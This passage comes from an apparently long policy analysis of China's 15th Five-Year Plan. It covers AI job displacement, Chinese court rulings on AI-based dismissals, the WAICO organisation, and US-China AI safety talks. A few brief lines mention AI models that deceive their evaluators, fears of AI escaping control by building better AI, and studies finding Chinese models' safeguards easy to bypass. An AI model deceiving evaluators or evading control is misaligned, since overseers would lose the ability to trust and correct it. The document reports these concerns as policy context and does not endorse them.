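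Other parts of Chapter 41 don't mention AI but would matter if it displaced many workers. In EUCLERA's translation, the state will evaluate how major policies and projects affect employment, use unemployment insurance funds to support training, and act against unlawful dismissals. It will also improve its early warning system for unemployment and its mechanism for preventing large-scale job losses.

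Unemployment is the only AI risk in the plan with a numerical target. Box 1 sets an indicative target of keeping the surveyed urban unemployment rate below 5.5 per cent. *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026) puts the 2025 average at 5.2 per cent, so the rate could rise a little without officials missing the target. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of work, so an accountant who loses a job to software and starts delivering meals still counts as employed.

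The plan's attention to jobs has a political explanation. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* points out that China has more than 700 million workers and that the Party sees a surge in unemployment as a threat to social stability. The State Council's *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), the thematic plan for employment, links jobs to the country's long-term stability and treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement. The five-year plan itself acknowledges "considerable pressure" on employment and incomes.

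Another reason is probably that officials can adapt their existing unemployment statistics, insurance funds and training programmes to AI's effect on jobs, but have no comparable tools for dealing with models that deceive their evaluators.

### The October guidelines

The State Council's August 2025 guidance on AI Plus had already called for more training and better assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a separate document on AI and jobs. The thematic plan came out in June, before that document, and ordered research into a system for monitoring AI's effect on employment and an early warning mechanism. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that vice minister Li Zhong announced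 an initiative on the subject on 10 October.

The guidelines, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), followed on 23 October, dated a week earlier. They are almost certainly the document promised in January, though they came from the General Office, which ranks above the ministry. They set 18 tasks for provincial governments and national departments. Because they are a policy document, they create no new penalties for companies.

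| Measure | Who acts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Warn affected workers early and help them change jobs | Employers | Encouraged |
| Assess job risks when reviewing "market access" projects that could hit employment hard | Reviewing authorities | Required |
| Assess job risks of other AI projects | Authorities | As conditions allow |
| Offer displaced workers guidance, training and job leads | Employment services | Required for eligible workers |
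| Survey jobs created and replaced, and changes in skills | Government departments | Required, with no date |
| Prepare plans for large-scale job losses linked to AI | Government departments | Required, with no date |

The guidelines encourage companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which companies introducing AI on a large scale would give workers advance notice and support. They don't specify how long the period should last, whether wages continue or who pays. A company that gave its staff one day's notice would not breach the guidelines, although ordinary labour law would still apply.

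In the Chinese text, the guidelines firmly require officials to assess job risks only for AI projects in the field of "market access", which apparently means projects that need official permission to enter a market. A city considering a permit for robotaxis would probably have to assess the effect on taxi drivers. A bank that replaces its call centre with a chatbot may need no such permit, and office work of that kind is where AI can spread fastest. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the requirement more broadly, saying that officials must assess job risks before approving high-impact AI projects. The guidelines also don't set a level of job losses at which officials should refuse or delay a project.

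Under another article, officials are to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and to control the "scope, strength and pace" of its use in labour-intensive industries. This is the closest the government has come to accepting slower adoption for a social goal. Local officials will have to reconcile this with the AI Plus targets, which reward fast adoption.

The guidelines tell officials to enforce companies' existing duties on pay, rest and workplace safety. They also call for action against employers who misuse algorithms to discriminate, invade workers' privacy or deprive them of rest. These provisions could help people who keep their jobs but are managed by software.

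### When an employer blames AI for a dismissal

Chinese labour law protects workers more firmly than the guidelines do. Under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, an employer can dismiss someone when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have failed to agree on changing it. The employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance. Compensation for an unlawful dismissal is twice the normal severance. The outcomes of four published cases depended on whether replacing a worker with AI or other automation counts as such a change.

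| Place and publication | Worker | Employer's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, December 2025 | Map data collector | AI had replaced the job | Unlawful |
| Hangzhou, April 2026 | Supervisor checking AI output | Models took over the work | Unlawful; over 260,000 yuan |
| Guangzhou, June 2026 | Graphic designer | AI could do the work | Unlawful; about 35,000 yuan more |
| Yantai, November 2026 | Cashier | Intelligent finance system | Unlawful; 78,000 yuan more |

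In the Beijing case, an arbitration panel found that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and could not pass the risks of that choice on to its employees, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

In the Hangzhou case, a worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of large language models. When models took over the checking, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed Zhou for refusing. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that this was not the kind of change the law covers, such as a relocation or merger, and that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable offer. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports an award of more than 260,000 yuan. The company had offered 311,695 yuan, so the award presumably came on top of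 that.

Fortune (2026) reports a broad statement from the Hangzhou court that companies cannot unilaterally lay off staff or cut pay because of technological progress. But the Workers' Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？法官详解* (2026) quotes the judge in the Guangzhou case, Chen Shiyuan, as saying that the question has no single answer. Chen says replacement by AI could justify a dismissal if the change in that industry and job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The job's function would also have to be permanently gone, with no realistic way to keep the worker through training or a transfer.

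The Guangzhou company failed that test because it was creating a new kind of design post at the same time. It claimed to have offered the designer that post orally but could not prove it. The Yantai company, which had abolished the post of a cashier with nine years' service, failed for similar reasons. According to the local news site Shuimu's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), it had judged the cashier unfit for other vacancies before any consultation and told the cashier it would not pursue a transfer. The company's trade union objected. The court also found no proof that the new system had made the dismissal necessary.

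Chen's test is very hard for an employer to pass. Employers usually adopt AI by choice, and as it spreads they will find it harder to argue that the results were unforeseeable. The rulings therefore give workers bargaining power, especially those with long service.

The rulings don't stop companies from replacing people. In all three court cases, the worker sought money rather than the old job. The Guangzhou designer's extra award came to about four months' pay, which a company could recover quickly if software did the work. The four victories for workers are also weak evidence of how such disputes usually end. Courts choose which cases to publicise, and the Hangzhou court released Zhou's as a model example just before International Workers' Day. Many people will also accept the first offer or never complain.

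### How many jobs has AI affected?

No published figure reliably separates the jobs China has lost to AI from those it has lost to weak demand or the property slump. The survey promised in Box 18 could eventually help, because the October guidelines extend it to cover how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how skills change.

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan already used AI. This could range from using a camera that spots faulty parts to running a largely automated factory.

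Xinhua also cites the recruitment platform Maimai, where new AI-related postings rose 789 per cent year on year from January to July 2026. The figure comes from one platform that specialises in technology companies, and Xinhua gives no starting number. Postings indicate demand for AI specialists, but they don't show how many people were hired or what is happening to the clerks whom those specialists' products might replace.

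The official count of new urban jobs, which covers the whole economy, reached 10.52 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). The count adds people who start work and subtracts those who retire or die, but it does not subtract those who are laid off. So it could stay high even if AI displaced many people who later found worse jobs.

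Youth unemployment is especially important to monitor. In August 2025, when new graduates were looking for work, the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18.9 per cent, more than three times the overall urban rate. Youth unemployment was high in China before generative AI spread, so AI can't be the main explanation. Pressure on the job market continued in 2026, when officials had to find opportunities for 12.7 million new graduates.

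Some evidence suggests that AI is making entry-level jobs harder to get. The consultancy PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026) analysed more than a billion job advertisements across six continents, including mainland China. In the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, employers were seven times as likely as in the least exposed ones to ask for abilities such as leadership and strategic thinking, which new graduates are unlikely to have much experience of. PwC also found that the companies with the largest productivity gains were raising pay and adding staff. This is encouraging, but AI may not be the cause, because successful companies tend to hire and to buy new technology anyway.

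Academic research on China lags behind the technology. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment Quality* (Zhang, Li and Ding, 2026) uses data on 30 provinces from 2011 to 2022, so it ends almost exactly when ChatGPT appeared. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026), a review of the wider literature by two Peking University economists, concludes that the effects depend partly on whether companies adopt the technology and how they reorganise work around it. It calls for better measurement of real adoption and for research on how reorganisation affects young and entry-level workers, which are the gaps that matter most for judging the plan.

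### Will the new jobs come in time?

Officials base their optimism mainly on history. In *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？*, the commentator Qiu (January 2026) argued that steam engines, assembly lines and industrial robots all replaced some jobs but created many others, without causing mass unemployment. Qiu accepted that AI may take over standardised and entry-level jobs, but expected this to push workers towards better ones. The Shanghai government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026) adds that the human resources ministry recognised 72 new occupations between 2021 and 2025, more than 20 of them related to AI. China's ageing population is another reason for optimism, because the country will need machines to do some of the work it lacks people to do.

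A list of new occupations doesn't show how many people work in them, or for how long. The AI boom created Zhou's job in Hangzhou, which was to check what language models produced. Language models took it over within about three years. The October guidelines encourage central and western regions to take on data labelling, which is similar work and could disappear in the same way.

The historical argument also leaves out the transition. Economists call the decades of the early Industrial Revolution when British output grew but workers' wages barely did "Engels' pause". Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, called such pauses temporary and attributed them to how people organise production, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). He may be right, but a pause of twenty years would still cover half of someone's working life.

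Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* quotes Shujing He of the consultancy Plenum, who judged in March that the government seemed to rank AI adoption above dealing with displacement in advance, leaving itself room to respond later. That was a fair reading of the five-year plan. The October guidelines add some advance preparation by requiring risk assessments and emergency plans before any large wave of layoffs. Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist, considers AI's effect on jobs highly uncertain and therefore wants institutions in place before it arrives. Cai also favours expanding services for which demand can grow a great deal, which would give displaced workers options outside the AI industry.

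The critics have the better argument about timing, because a company can cut a job in a month, while a new industry takes years to grow and may grow in another province. If the new jobs do arrive quickly, early preparation will have cost little. The weakest part of that preparation is the voluntary buffer period. A fixed notice period for large employers, combined with retraining, would give workers time to move before their wages stopped. The unemployment insurance funds that Chapter 41 already makes available could cover part of the retraining.

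Even that wouldn't help graduates whom no company hires. The courts can't compensate someone who never had a contract, and a company that stops recruiting juniors has nobody to notify. The guidelines mainly offer this group AI training courses and support for starting a business, which will help only if employers want to hire the people who finish the courses or customers want to buy what the new businesses sell.

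## How does the plan relate to proposals for international AI governance?

Most of the plan's AI provisions, including those on jobs, apply only inside China. The few that concern other countries deal mainly with sharing technology and writing common rules, and hardly at all with preventing dangerous AI. Four months after the NPC approved the plan, China acted on these provisions by founding a new intergovernmental organisation. China's most direct talks about AI safety, however, have been with the United States, outside that organisation.

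### The international clauses

Under Box 10 of the plan, the state will promote the establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), set up an international centre for cooperation on AI applications, and build an AI cooperation platform under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. It will also encourage interested countries to write regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical guidelines together.

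Chapter 14, Section 3, which directly follows the five sentences on regulation, calls for an AI governance framework with broad participation by all countries and promises to help the Global South, roughly the developing world, build its AI capacity. The same section covers e-commerce, digital payments, smart cities and computing centres abroad. Chapter 24 deals with Chinese proposals for AI rules, and Chapter 22 with AI firms' expansion into foreign markets. The plan therefore closely links AI diplomacy and AI exports.

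Neither Box 10's entry on foreign cooperation nor Section 3 mentions AI risks. Section 3 calls for more agreement on data security and privacy, but it doesn't mention dangerous models or warnings between governments. Miao Wei, the former minister who proposed emergency drills, was more direct in March 2026, when he pointed out that AI crosses borders and called for international cooperation on problems such as cybercrime, according to AI Safety in China.

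AI Safety in China finds no significant shift in the plan's approach to international governance, and the earlier documents support this finding. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) highlights two of its principles: respect for national sovereignty in how countries use AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations. The Initiative also opposed technological monopolies and measures that disrupt AI supply chains, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports. A plan to train and equip developing countries followed a year later, according to the foreign affairs magazine India's World.

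In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also formally proposed WAICO there, with Shanghai as its likely home, according to Fudan University. The Action Plan called for a system of risk tests, shared information about threats and emergency response, as well as infrastructure and open-source software. Eight months later, the five-year plan kept WAICO and the help for developing countries but left these safety measures out of its international clauses. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary to repeat them. But a ministry that wants to work with foreign governments on AI emergencies will find better support in the Action Plan than in the five-year plan.

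### WAICO's members

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More countries joined within weeks, and five of them, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at a meeting with a Chinese official on 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. By 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, Yicai reports.

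In early August, SESEC listed 37 members of the organisation. Sixteen were in Asia, counting Russia, and 13 in Africa. The others were Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia in Europe. India's World says that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders and that none is likely to join. Neither India nor Thailand was on the August list, although Thailand's prime minister attended the conference where China launched the organisation.

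A Chinese centre for scientific exchange estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and China accounts for more than 40 per cent of that. Still, few international bodies on AI have included so many poor countries from the start.

Few WAICO members develop advanced AI, and China is the only one whose companies compete near the frontier. WAICO's rules would not cover the American companies that lead the field, so even an ambitious rule on frontier models would at first apply mainly to Chinese developers. China could adopt such a rule domestically without the agreement of 37 other governments.

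The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the NPC Standing Committee ratified it on 6 November, and Guo said China was the first country to do so. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement in a resolution published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China. If that acceptance counts as a ratification, one more would be enough. Guo indicated in November that the organisation was still being set up.

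### What WAICO can and cannot do

The best account of the agreement is a legal commentary by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The agreement gives WAICO six functions, all limited to civilian AI:

- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it
- cooperation on training and other capacity building
- coordinating members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
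- scientific cooperation and open-source software
- promoting global AI governance in line with UN work
- working with other international organisations

None of these functions allows WAICO to carry out inspections, demand a model for testing or order a company to delay a release, and none obliges members to report accidents. One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks jointly and promote safe, secure and ethical AI, but under the agreement the members decide how to do so.

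Members act through a Council, served by a Secretariat. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founding members ratified and the minimum number attended, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras worries more that, with only three members, two would form a quorum and could take decisions in the name of a world organisation.

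These voting rules don't give China a veto, but as host, founder and probably the largest contributor, it will have far more influence than its one vote gives it. Members' annual dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may take account of members' ability to pay. The agreement also allows gifts from companies and individuals if the Council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. The second condition will be hard to apply because WAICO introduces its members to AI suppliers, and one of those suppliers could give it money without asking for anything improper.

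Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. That seems a long way off, because binding rules would deter some of the governments that China wants to recruit, and respect for national sovereignty has been central to China's proposals since 2023.

WAICO's relationship with the UN is awkward. The 2023 Initiative supported discussing a new AI institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is independent of the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out, though it follows the principles of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural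 development" of Xi's Initiative. The article's headline exaggerates, since the Global Partnership on AI, which SESEC treats as WAICO's counterpart among richer countries, already existed.

### The Shanghai meeting and its ethics plan

China launched WAICO around the 2026 World AI Conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July and was also a high-level meeting on AI governance. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended. The Chinese chair issued a 15-point statement, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published in English as *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

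Unlike the plan's international clauses, the statement covers safety at some length. It calls for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems, the same combination Xi described to the Politburo in 2025. Like Chapter 14, it also calls for "tiered" management. It says that AI must always remain under human control, and that AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide and do. It warns that frontier models could threaten power grids, banks and telecommunications, and asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence". It proposes global crisis management and emergency response to deal with the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.

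The faulty open-weight model described earlier would require a global response mechanism. WAICO could be one channel for warning its members. But the statement proposes global crisis mechanisms only for deliberate abuse, not accidents, and makes no one responsible for them. As a chair's statement, it also doesn't commit the governments that attended to anything.

The remaining points, which concern growth more than safety, cover open source, energy, jobs, culture, international trade rules for AI, stable supply chains, and mutual recognition of standards. Mutual recognition could still matter a good deal for safety. If a country accepted Chinese test results, a chatbot that passed the filing tests might enter its market without further checks, even though those tests don't cover weapons or loss of control.

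MIIT and unnamed "relevant parties" guided a separate action plan on international AI ethics, released on the conference's opening day. According to People's Daily Online's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the action plan calls on countries to act on ethics throughout the AI lifecycle, sort risks into categories and tiers, and adapt their rules quickly. It also promotes open-source tools for explaining models' decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias, and calls on companies along the supply chain to clarify who is responsible for what.

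Much of the proposal restates Chinese domestic policy for other countries, including the tiers and lifecycle management that the Five-Year Plan has yet to define for China. Countries are to act "in light of their national conditions", so a government could support the proposal without changing anything. The proposal has no equivalent of the ethics committees that Chinese organisations must set up for sensitive research. MIIT will work with international organisations to carry it out, with a focus on developing countries. The shared tools are the most promising part, because a university in Zambia could use a free program for detecting bias even if its government had no ethics rules.

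### China at the United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. The Dialogue held its first session, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva in July 2026 and had the panel's first report to consider, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

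China has supported both bodies, and the chair said in the Shanghai statement that both should play their "due roles". The United States has taken the opposite position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes it as the only country to push back, with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China aligned itself with developing countries and called for every nation to be included.

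China gives up little by supporting the UN process. Magliveras points out that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. China can therefore present itself as a defender of global governance without accepting any outside limit on its developers. Its support still has some value because governments that disagree about almost everything else could use the panel's findings as a shared account of what frontier models can do, especially if Chinese and American laboratories both gave the panel evidence.

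### The Chinese approach compared with others

China has strict, detailed rules at home and relies on voluntary cooperation abroad. The main foreign approaches divide the work differently.

| Approach | Who takes part | Main risks covered | What is binding | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members, mostly developing countries | Unequal access; safety and ethics in general terms | Membership duties such as dues; no duties for developers | Nobody |
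| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members | All civilian risks, at the level of evidence and debate | Nothing | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | EU states, and companies that supply AI there | Safety, basic rights, severe risks from the most capable models | Duties for developers and users | Regulators, who can impose fines |
| Safety summits | Dozens of countries, including China | Severe risks at first, later also access and growth | Nothing | Companies report on themselves |
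| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Testing of advanced models | Nothing | Institutes compare methods |
| American proposals to pace AI | US developers, then other countries | Loss of control, AI that builds better AI | A law, if Congress passes one | Outside evaluators and government |

The clearest difference between the European Union's AI Act and WAICO is that the Act is law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others such as hiring and medical devices, and obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks. Fines for banned uses can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so a Chinese developer may have a clearer legal duty under EU law than under Chinese law to test for severe risks. Brookings reports that the EU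 deferred part of the Act in 2026.

Europe also has a treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites. It legally obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to withdrawal. The EU, the United States and Britain endorsed it. In August 2026, almost two years after it opened for signature, Magliveras found that no state had ratified it, so Western governments, too, had endorsed common AI rules without agreeing to be bound by them.

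The AI safety summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China and the United States both signed a declaration on severe risks. Later summits covered more subjects and attracted more countries. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, at least 75 countries signed a non-binding declaration on sharing AI's benefits, according to Dear Hueman's *75 Nations Just Signed an AI Declaration* (2026). Sharing benefits is much closer to China's theme than to Bletchley's focus on severe risks.

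Members of the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in 2024, compare ways of testing advanced models. The network does more of the technical work needed to address severe risks than WAICO is likely to do soon, but China, one of the two leading AI powers, is still not a member. Kenya, a founding member of both bodies, would be a natural place to compare the tests each recommends, though its own institutions are small.

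The American proposals of 2026 respond to a worry that companies will use AI to build better AI faster than anyone can control it. WAICO's agreement doesn't mention this worry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Under his proposal, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

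For severe risks, these proposals are better designed than anything in the plan or in WAICO's agreement, because they apply before release and include someone to check. But they are only proposals, and they can't work for long without China, because an American company will resist a 90-day wait if a Chinese competitor can use the time to catch up.

### Has Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown?

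The sentence about prudence in the Shanghai statement is the closest thing to an official Chinese position on slowing down. The statement came out 11 days before the employees' letter, so it was not a reply, and prudence does not rule out moving quickly. The plan repeatedly calls for acceleration, and Chinese policy since 2023 has opposed foreign measures that hold back other countries' AI.

Chinese officials would probably be suspicious of a formal limit on the pace of AI development. If every developer slowed down equally, American companies would keep their lead and their better chips. An offer that combined slower development with looser chip controls might interest Beijing more, but Washington would give up the advantage that makes an agreement attractive to China. Xi's remarks suggest that he wants cooperation on risks without a limit on progress. In November 2026 he urged the two countries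 to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Talks between Beijing and Washington

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than their speeches suggest. Their officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, according to the ITU. A meeting in September 2026 was the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration, though *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as their first ever.

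Xi visited the United States that month, and he and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The name does nothing for safety and could confuse people who use the term for AI far beyond human ability. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by October officials were discussing whether the leaders' next meeting could result in AI cooperation.

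That meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarizes the public positions in its headline. In private, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could mean anything from a short list of forbidden uses to joint tests of new models, and the agreement's value depends almost entirely on which the two sides intend.

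The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China understands the agreement the same way, it is considerably broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge and covers a subject missing from both the plan's military chapters and WAICO's civilian mandate.

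Neither government could easily verify such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval, and an army can change the software overnight. The word "involved" is also weak, because a soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every decision but may not judge any of them. The safety channel is more modest and easier to check, since either side can test it by calling the other.

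Trade disputes could still undo this progress. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, while their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Nuclear rivals have kept hotlines open through much worse disputes, so a channel for AI emergencies could survive this one. Joint testing of frontier models would be harder, since each side would suspect the other of looking for secrets.

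### Including the excluded, or winning influence?

Supporters see China's international programme as help for countries that rich states left out when they wrote the first AI rules. Xinhua quotes Guterres as saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites China's offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and argues that WAICO gives the Global South a stronger voice.

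American policy makes that offer more attractive. *Two Symphonies, One World* summarises an argument by Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment that the US government wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies but has no diplomatic agenda of its own and has cut the staff who would carry one out. Countries such as Lesotho or Laos that want to train engineers may have no competing American offer.

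Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can help make state control of information look normal. He says it can do this without replacing any existing body, because training officials, setting standards and building networks gradually shape what counts as good practice. WAICO's rules on observers fit this concern. SESEC reports that the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but this provision doesn't extend to human rights groups.

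Chinese state media openly seek to spread the country's methods. *A vision for AI development* (闫, 2026), published in the official magazine Beijing Review, attacks unnamed countries for "tech-hegemony thinking" and presents China's mix of state oversight, courts and company self-regulation as a model that others can copy. Some parts of the model, such as the hidden labels in AI-generated files, are worth copying. But a government that adopted the whole filing standard would also get its list of forbidden political subjects, and could easily replace China's subjects with its own.

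Chapter 22 and WAICO's matching of suppliers with customers make the commercial motive just as plain. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the CEIAS collection, thinks China aims to make its open-weight models the global default by offering them cheaply to countries that care more about cost than about a few extra points on a benchmark. But she notes that anyone can run an open model without paying its developer, so Chinese companies may win users across the world and still struggle to make a profit.

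Veronika Blablová of CEIAS offers the most persuasive reading. She thinks WAICO has so far mainly brought together projects that China was already running with individual countries, and she expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that members install than through WAICO's documents. On that view, the generous and self-interested accounts describe the same activity. Training a Kenyan engineer to use a Chinese model, for example, helps Kenya and also gives a Chinese company a likely customer.

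The motive matters less to people in the member countries than whether the systems they receive are safe. Blablová cites studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to bypass than those of comparable Western models, and suggests that WAICO could help by promoting stricter tests. The CAC's rules protect users in mainland China but not, for example, a clinic in Zambia that installs a Chinese model, and many of WAICO's poorer members have no regulator able to test such a model.

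## How far have the provisions been carried out, and how can that be checked?

By December 2026, China's many AI regulators had had nearly nine months to act on the plan. They had made the most progress on clauses about systems they already ran, such as filing. Clauses that called for something new had mostly led to drafts, voluntary frameworks and further plans. The government has promised to report publicly on progress, but none of the AI safety clauses sets a numerical target, so officials could claim success on almost any of them.

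### How the government reviews the plan

Chapter 62 provides for continuous monitoring and two formal evaluations, one midway through the plan and one at the end. The Party's Central Committee sees both evaluations first and, with its approval, the government reports the mid-term results to the NPC Standing Committee and the final evaluation to the full NPC. The Standing Committee heard the previous plan's mid-term review in December 2023, so the next one is likely in late 2028. Auditors and the Party's discipline inspectors also check progress. The government promises to publish the state of implementation "in a timely manner" (EUCLERA's translation).

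An earlier check is possible every March, when the NDRC reports to the NPC on the past year and proposes a plan for the new one. The NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026) opens by stating that China met its main goals for 2025. It also promises faster work on an AI risk prevention framework, so the next report, due in March 2027, should explain what came of that work. If it only repeats the promise, that may suggest little progress.

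Reviewers can tell whether officials missed a numerical target, such as the one for air pollution. For the AI risk clauses, they can only list the rules, offices and standards that officials produced, which doesn't show whether AI systems became safer. Chapter 61 warns officials against "formalism", the Party's word for paperwork done for show, but reviews that count documents encourage it.

Chapter 1 of the plan suggests how the plan's own results will be reported. It concludes that China accomplished the main tasks of the 14th Five-Year Plan "with success", citing figures on research spending, jobs, life expectancy, air quality and forests. It does not mention AI governance. It also omits the fall in carbon emissions per unit of GDP, for which the 14th plan had set a binding target of 18 per cent. An outsider can notice that omission and look up the figure, but there is no equivalent figure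 for AI safety.

Chapter 12's promise to "establish" rules for the use of training data is easier to check than most, because if no such rules exist in 2030, the promise will have failed.

### What became of the last plan's promises

The 14th plan's record suggests how reliable such promises are. Its clearest success was on data. The plan called for faster basic legislation on data security and personal information, and laws on both took effect before the end of 2021. But the legislature had published drafts of both laws in 2020, so the plan was backing bills that were already well advanced. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the laws apply whenever an AI system handles personal information or important data.

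Two other promises also led to rules. In 2022 the CAC introduced security assessments for sending data abroad, and in 2024 it relaxed the requirements. The 2023 measures followed the plan's call for better ethics review rules.

The promise on data ownership was carried out less fully. The 14th plan called for a basic system of property rights in data, and in December 2022 the Party and the State Council issued a policy document on the subject, but no law followed. The 15th plan again promises to establish and improve such a system, now with a unified national register, which implies that the earlier work was unfinished. The 14th plan's proposal to explore a regulatory framework for driverless vehicles was also only partly carried out. Cities wrote rules, but the Standing Committee did not take up the revision of the national traffic law until August 2026.

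The 14th plan's only line on AI safety called for faster innovation in AI *anquan* technology. Nobody can say whether officials kept that promise, because the plan set no baseline. Chinese institutes did more safety research in 2025 than in 2021, but so did institutes in most countries with an AI industry.

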